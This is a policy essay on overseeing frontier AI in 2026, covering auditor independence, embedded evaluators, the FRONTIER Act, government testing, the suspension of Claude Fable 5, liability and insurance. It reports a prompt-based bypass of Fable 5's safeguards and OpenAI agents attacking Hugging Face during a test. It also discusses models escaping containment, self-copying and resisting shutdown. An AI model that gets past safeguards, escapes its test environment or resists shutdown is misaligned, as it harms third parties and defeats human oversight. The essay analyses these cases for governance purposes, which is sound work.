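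Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to recheck some of their readings. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited polluted less.

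The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Smoke is also much easier to recheck than the danger of an AI model. The experiment is still a strong argument against letting companies choose their own auditors. A government could do the same for AI by charging developers a levy and randomly assigning each one an auditor from a list of qualified organisations. The assignment would have to account for expertise and conflicts of interest, which might leave only two or three organisations to choose from.

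Most current plans don't go that far. Companies pick their own auditors under the Accord, and would pick and pay their own under the FRONTIER Act. The bill forbids a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. But a company could still replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract ends.

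Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this approach across the country, expects competition to keep verifiers honest, because the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails. Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended a proper repair that the developer didn't make. This gives it a good reason to look for faults. But it would have little else to fear, since injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, and the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only a few licensed verifiers.

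The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed parts of the same problem. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and giving developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. A register makes it easier to find and remove bad auditors, but a legal defence makes a certificate more valuable, which would give companies more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

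Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and a national "auditor of auditors". They model the last on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The board's record suggests that expectations for such a body should be modest. In about 46% of the financial audits that its staff reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff pick risky audits to review, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the auditors are experienced firms working to standards that took decades to develop.

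### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and follow its models as they develop. The main argument for them is that the accidents of 2026 happened during tests and training runs lasting days or weeks, so an auditor who visits once a year would have arrived too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could ask about a strange result on the day it appeared, or notice that a team had skipped a test to meet a launch date. They could also help rivals trust each other, because companies would find it harder to hide progress if an outsider could confirm what they were training.

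They can also fail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had dozens of examiners working inside Wells Fargo while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2017 the office's own review found that examiners had known in 2010 of hundreds of whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation are in a weaker position than those examiners, who had legal authority and were paid by the government.

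Much therefore depends on the terms evaluators work under. An evaluator who sees only what the safety team chooses to show is close to being a consultant. To be an independent check, evaluators need to be able to read training logs themselves and warn a government or the public without the company's permission, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for asking awkward questions. Even good access might not have exposed the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's own monitoring missed it. The evaluators would have needed either better tools or the time to read records that nobody else was reading.

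The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers some of these powers. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to its staff and systems on request. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to tell the company and the government, both at the same time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena reports that the draft would have gone to up to eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

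In those seven weeks, the sponsors shortened the deadline for developers to report an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. They also changed how companies are classified. The draft counted a company as large if it had $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The bill instead creates three tiers based mainly on spending on AI.

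| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
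| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. It probably protects startups, but the thresholds leave gaps. A company has to meet both conditions to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with much less computation.

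Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the main reporting and audit rules, with each day counting as a separate violation. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, so a company that was slow to fix a problem could pay much more than under the state laws. The ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it covers only the reports published with each model, and only statements the company knows are inaccurate.

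The June draft included a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill does not. This is a serious omission, since staff are often the only people who know that a published report is false. Some states may go further. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah Representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would combine published safety protocols and incident reports with protection for employees.

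The bill would also start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Once it had licensed a verifier that was ready to take clients, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. Even if the department met its deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, the first judgement on a leading developer's safeguards might not arrive until two years after the bill became law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. It also asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready and to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

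The bill is also weak on what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill doesn't itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It leaves the Commerce Department to decide when they become compulsory, and otherwise provides an emergency order for imminent catastrophes. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

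Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made when decisions are made. The bill makes companies and verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. This requirement doesn't help if nobody wrote down why a team judged a model safe to run, because an auditor who asks six months later will get a less accurate account.

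The attack on Hugging Face exposed a further gap. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment, or how companies keep a model from getting out of its test environment. He hoped a committee would take up the bill in September, but by the middle of that month Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

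Trahan then began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would require companies to report more kinds of incident and would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The audits would begin before there was a finished model to test, and would cover the development that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

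Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

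## Government testing, licences and orders to stop

An auditor can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer still decides whether to release it. A government can take over part of that decision by testing models itself. It can also block a release or stop work already under way. The table lists these powers in rough order of strength.

| Power | What officials can do | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
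|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examine a model if the developer agrees | The British and American testing institutes | In operation |
| Compulsory testing | Demand access to a model and, in stronger versions, block it if it fails | Anthropic's proposed agency | Proposal |
| Licence before release | Keep a model off the market until they approve it | Microsoft's 2023 plan | Proposal |
| Licence before training | Forbid a developer to start building a model until they approve | Microsoft's 2023 plan to license data centres | Proposal |
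| Emergency stop | Halt development or withdraw a model that people already use | The FRONTIER Act's emergency order | Bill |

A power to block models and a licence requirement work differently when officials are slow. If an agency can block models that fail its tests but hasn't finished testing by launch day, the company can usually release the model anyway, whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait.

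Requiring a licence before training is also difficult because there is no model to test yet. Officials can judge only the developer's plans, its security and the computers it will use. As Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, Microsoft's plan therefore covered the data centres that train powerful models as well as the release of the models, and asked for advance notice of large training runs.

### The British and American institutes

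The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. Companies give it models before release. Its staff study how much a model helps with hacking, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

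The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers have agreed to let it test unreleased models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. CAISI has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as intended). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

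CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a third of it borrowed from another government fund. The think tank IFP estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. A House bill would write the center's duties into law, but a spending ceiling limits the bill's funding to $20 million.

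The same administration has also made CAISI less useful. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports of the ban in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Developers can still use unpublished results to fix their models, but customers and Congress can't see them, and outsiders can't judge how good the tests were. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that nobody disclosed.

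The British institute depends on companies' goodwill to test models before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which had not verified the story. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations did get access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes concern among British officials and institute staff, some of whom feared that American laboratories were turning protectionist.

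Anthropic had not explained the decision when these reports appeared, and it may have had a good reason. But eleven days after the launch, Amodei was urging every frontier developer to let in outside evaluators. No rule stopped Anthropic, the company that argues hardest for outside testing, from leaving out the best-funded public tester, so any other company could do the same. That same month, a parliamentary committee called for a law that would give the institute a statutory basis, Mondaq reports. Such a law would prevent companies from leaving the institute out only if it also required them to hand over their models, and Britain could enforce that only against companies that want to do business there.

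### What the June 2026 order set up

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave American security agencies their own role in voluntary testing. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the following process.

1. The agencies develop secret tests of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
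2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of essential services, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which companies and agencies can find software flaws and distribute repairs.

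The 30-day period settled a dispute over how long the delay could last. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026). A developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse an NSA assessment of it. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA might not tell the developer the result.

The order's tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered. CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

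Officials finished the process in early August and showed it only to the companies taking part. They also classified the threshold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the process covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know who the trusted partners would be or whether they included any foreign government. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers, but a government can keep the test secret and still publish who must be tested, by whom and with what right of appeal.

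Models with open weights are exempt, though officials told companies that they were considering an extension to such models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Even then, a voluntary American process would do little about China's open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said it "was never going to be the right tool" for them, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall open weights after publication, so only a test before release could make a difference.

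### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required licences for two models already in use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking.

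Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report and acted on it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
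| 18 June | Four House members ask the department for its legal authority and evidence |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. His letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Lutnick gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply and did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

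Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that nobody is known to have used export controls against a particular frontier model before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that laws about transferring technology have become rules about who may use it.

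The legal case was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both provisions let the department restrict exports, but a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never receives the model. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

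The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But according to the essay, people can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. The department had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model's weights. It lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, so a court may not rule on the question.

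The order of 2 June didn't prevent any of this. Its disclaimer about licensing applies only to its section on testing, and another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It says every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic's claim is specific enough for a rival to check, and the company would have been foolish to invent it while asking the same officials to restore its product.

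Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026) whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first, and what the company had to do to get its model back.

No one ever publicly answered the last question. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown but had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among Trump's advisers and several business leaders. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026),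 but a developer can't test its next model against that standard.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. TechCentral quoted the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as calling the order "a standing policy tool" that could be used against any inconvenient company.

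A short stop was defensible. When officials hear on a Friday that someone has got past the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking tools, they can't tell immediately whether the gap is narrow or wide. Losing access for a weekend does little harm compared with an attack on hospitals. But checking whether weaker models could do the same takes days at most. The rest of the stop is much harder to defend, particularly if the government's own testers thought the safeguards were strong.

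Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such bypasses. The scale would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same.

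### When the test is wrong

Even a fair process would make mistakes. Suppose 100 new models are tested and 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| All models | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

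The public faces one dangerous model instead of five. But about 70% of the models the agency stops are safe, so their developers can truthfully say that the agency is usually wrong when it stops a model.

Officials could make the test stricter. If a lower threshold let them catch 95% of the dangerous models but made them stop 30% of the safe ones, they would miss 0.25 dangerous models instead of 1, and wrongly stop 28.5 safe ones instead of 9.5. They would stop about 25 more safe models for each additional dangerous one they caught. That would be worthwhile if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but not if it would help vandals deface websites. The right threshold therefore depends on the harm, so officials can't justify their choice without saying what harm they fear.

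It also helps to test only the models most likely to be dangerous. If a first check of capabilities narrows the 100 models to 20, and all 5 dangerous ones are among them, the original test still stops an average of 4 dangerous models but only 1.5 safe ones. The NSA's secret benchmark could serve as the first check for hacking. But if one of the five dangerous models has open weights and is exempt, the agency catches an average of 3.2 instead of 4.

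Waiting for results delays safe models more than wrong verdicts do. If every model waits 30 days, the 95 safe ones are delayed by a total of 2,850 days. If the 9.5 wrongly stopped ones each need another 60 days to be cleared, that adds only 570. A 90-day wait would have delayed the safe models by a total of 8,550 days, and a 14-day wait by 1,330. So the argument over the length of the review in the June order mattered a great deal, at least to companies that would otherwise have been ready to launch. Officials can save much of this time by testing while the developer does its own final checks.

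Developers would want a right of appeal, and the events of June show why. But appeals can also lead to mistakes. If a second, independent test with the same error rates decided appeals for all 13.5 stopped models, it would free 8.55 of the 9.5 safe ones, but also 0.8 of the 4 dangerous ones. The public would then face 1.8 dangerous models instead of 1. An agency can reduce that risk by asking for a repair before it retests a model, as the government in effect did with Fable 5.

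A test before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. If two of the five dangerous models would do their damage during training or internal use, the test could catch only the other three, and would catch 2.4 of them on average. To prevent such accidents, officials would have to examine models at several points during development and check the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment.

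All these numbers depend on who does the testing. If weak testers catch only half of the dangerous models, an average of 2.5 of the five reach the public with the government's approval. Customers might then take fewer precautions than if nobody had tested anything. Good testers are expensive. Thomas estimated that an industry standards body would cost roughly $1 million a year per person. At that rate, CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for 15 people, with nothing left for computers. Anthropic has offered government testers its engineers and significant computing power. This would ease the shortage but make the testers depend on a company they are supposed to judge.

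### Who should be able to block a release?

Anthropic proposes an agency that could block any model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants to build CAISI up into the government's main testing body but doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Without that power, CAISI could correctly judge a model to be dangerous and the company could still release it.

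Meta rejects any review before release. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff.

His alternative has two advantages over giving officials a model 30 days before launch. Officials who see the model halfway through training have more time to prepare, and they might notice dangerous behaviour before it is in wide use inside the company. But a partly trained model can gain dangerous abilities later, so officials would need to check it again at the end of training. Meta's plan also gives them no way to stop the release if they find something alarming. The plan would work better as an early stage of compulsory testing than as a replacement for it.

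The White House has shown little enthusiasm for any formal AI regulator. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

If Congress created the power, it would have to decide which agency should hold it. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has national security expertise and already works with AI companies on supercomputing. A security department would probably care more about hacking and weapons, but it would also be more inclined to keep its findings secret and might want the most dangerous models for itself. A separate agency would avoid both conflicts of interest, but it would take years to build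 and have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Orders to stop

An emergency power lets officials act on a danger that testing missed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to an experiment that has gone wrong inside a laboratory.

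If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is right, Fable 5 would not have met that standard, and the bill would have given officials little justification for the shutdown in June. They could still send another letter, though, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls. The power also depends on somebody telling the secretary in time, which OpenAI could not have done during the attack on Hugging Face.

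Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting other agencies, the department could order a company to slow a system down or switch it off. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million for each day, and up to $20 million if it defied an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

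The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model when people know least about it, because it has no earnings from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover that attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

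Even the higher penalty may be too small for the largest companies. A system that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in $20 million a day, so a company whose system earns more than that could lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. A court could force the company to obey, but too slowly for an emergency. As of late November, the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

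The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Representative Ro Khanna, a cosponsor, plans a separate bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. That bill would last until federal safeguards are in place, and company employees who deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

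A pause of this kind avoids hidden dangers during training by stopping the training itself. It also avoids the test errors above by treating every model over the line as dangerous. But society loses the benefits the safe models would have brought, and companies outside American jurisdiction can carry on. Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody knows how to test a superintelligence, so an 80% catch rate would be far too optimistic, and that after a single miss there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

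The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the ban would apply to models that companies already sell, since Amodei says AI is speeding up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents have broken into other people's computers. If a model had to meet all of them, regulators might not be able to prove that it was illegal until they had tried and failed to shut it down.

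## Legal liability and insurance

A ban or a licence forces officials to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. Under liability law, a company can release what it likes but must pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. This approach appeals to the Trump administration, which dislikes new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, the president's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it did not specify a penalty for companies that fail to do so.

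### How damages make a company careful

American courts mostly decide accident cases under one of two rules. Under negligence, an injured person must show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products.

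Suppose an accident with a new AI agent would cost strangers $100 million, and each month of testing costs the developer $0.8 million.

| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $0.8 million | 3% | $3 million | $3.8 million |
| 2 | $1.6 million | 2% | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | $2.4 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $3.9 million |

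The developer should test for two months. The second month costs $0.8 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm, but a third would prevent only $0.5 million. Economists call this the efficient level of care, at which the last dollar spent on precaution prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the developer tests for two months because it bears every cost in the table. A negligence rule can have the same effect. If courts consider two months reasonable, a developer that tests for that long spends $1.6 million and owes its victims nothing, which is cheaper than testing less and paying damages. But the victims then bear the remaining risk, and the court has to know that two months is the right amount. That is difficult because norms of reasonable safety in AI are still emerging, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out.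 A developer that owes nothing as long as it is careful also has little reason to ask whether it should run a risky experiment at all.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a negligence case might go. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington about whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment well enough, monitored its agents and acted quickly once it knew. A court would ask the same questions. Hugging Face could easily show that OpenAI's agents caused the attack, since OpenAI has admitted it. Injury would be harder to establish, because Hugging Face's losses were probably modest and American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. A lawsuit might therefore cost OpenAI very little, even though this was the best-known AI accident of 2026.

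The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability for catastrophic harm, partly because victims can't prove negligence when only the AI lab has access to the evidence. This problem is real but may be smaller than the institute suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's servers.

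It is less clear who should pay when a customer or a criminal directs the model. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House advised that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Taken literally, this would protect even a developer whose careless safeguards let a criminal attack a hospital. The advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's later enthusiasm for liability.

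Developers also use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it may let the developer recover the damages from a customer who had no way to fix the model.

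AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises the broader objection that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended. Judges learned to handle cases about cars and medicines, but it took them decades.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Liability fails most badly when a company can't pay the damages it owes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, saving society an average of $5 billion a year. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $0.1 billion a year to it. If the precaution costs $0.3 billion a year, the developer will skip it, although society would gain almost 17 times the cost. Stricter liability wouldn't help, because the developer would already owe more than it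 could pay.

Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $100 billion of insurance, and the insurer bases the premium on the risk. A fair premium is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it. The precaution now saves the developer $0.5 billion and costs $0.3 billion, so the developer pays for it. (If victims could still claim the developer's own $20 billion once the insurance ran out, the precaution would be worth $0.6 billion to the developer.) The developer would still reject a precaution that cost $2 billion, though society would gain $3 billion from it.

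The example leaves out future profits, which the owners would also lose if a disaster destroyed the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the fear of losing those profits can make a company more careful than its assets alone would. This happens when the company's main worry is a ruinous lawsuit. A company more worried about running out of money takes even less care than its small assets would predict, and a startup in a race seems closer to this second case.

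Compulsory insurance has reduced pollution in at least one industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers put up financial security for the cost of cleaning up their wells. About 5% of producers left the industry, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and the rest polluted less.

### What insurers can and can't correct

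Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it by making clients pay part of each loss, inspecting them, charging risky ones more, and refusing to insure those that ignore safety rules. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard and the company's incentives have a flaw that an insurer can correct.

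| Why a company takes too little care | What an insurer can do about it |
|---|---|
| It couldn't pay for a disaster | Charge for the risk in advance, if the law makes the company buy cover |
| Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it | Fund research that all its clients share |
| A rival's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation | Hold all its clients to a common standard |
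| It expects a government rescue | Take on part of the risk, often with explicit government backing for the rest |
| Its leaders underestimate rare disasters | Put a yearly price on them |
| Being first pays better than being safe | Enforce a minimum standard, but not the efficient level of care |
| It is short of money | Enforce a minimum standard, but not the efficient level of care |
| Courts demand the same care from companies with different costs | Very little |

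Insurers are most useful when a rare catastrophe harms strangers, and least useful when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. In December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, Trout's paper gave the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

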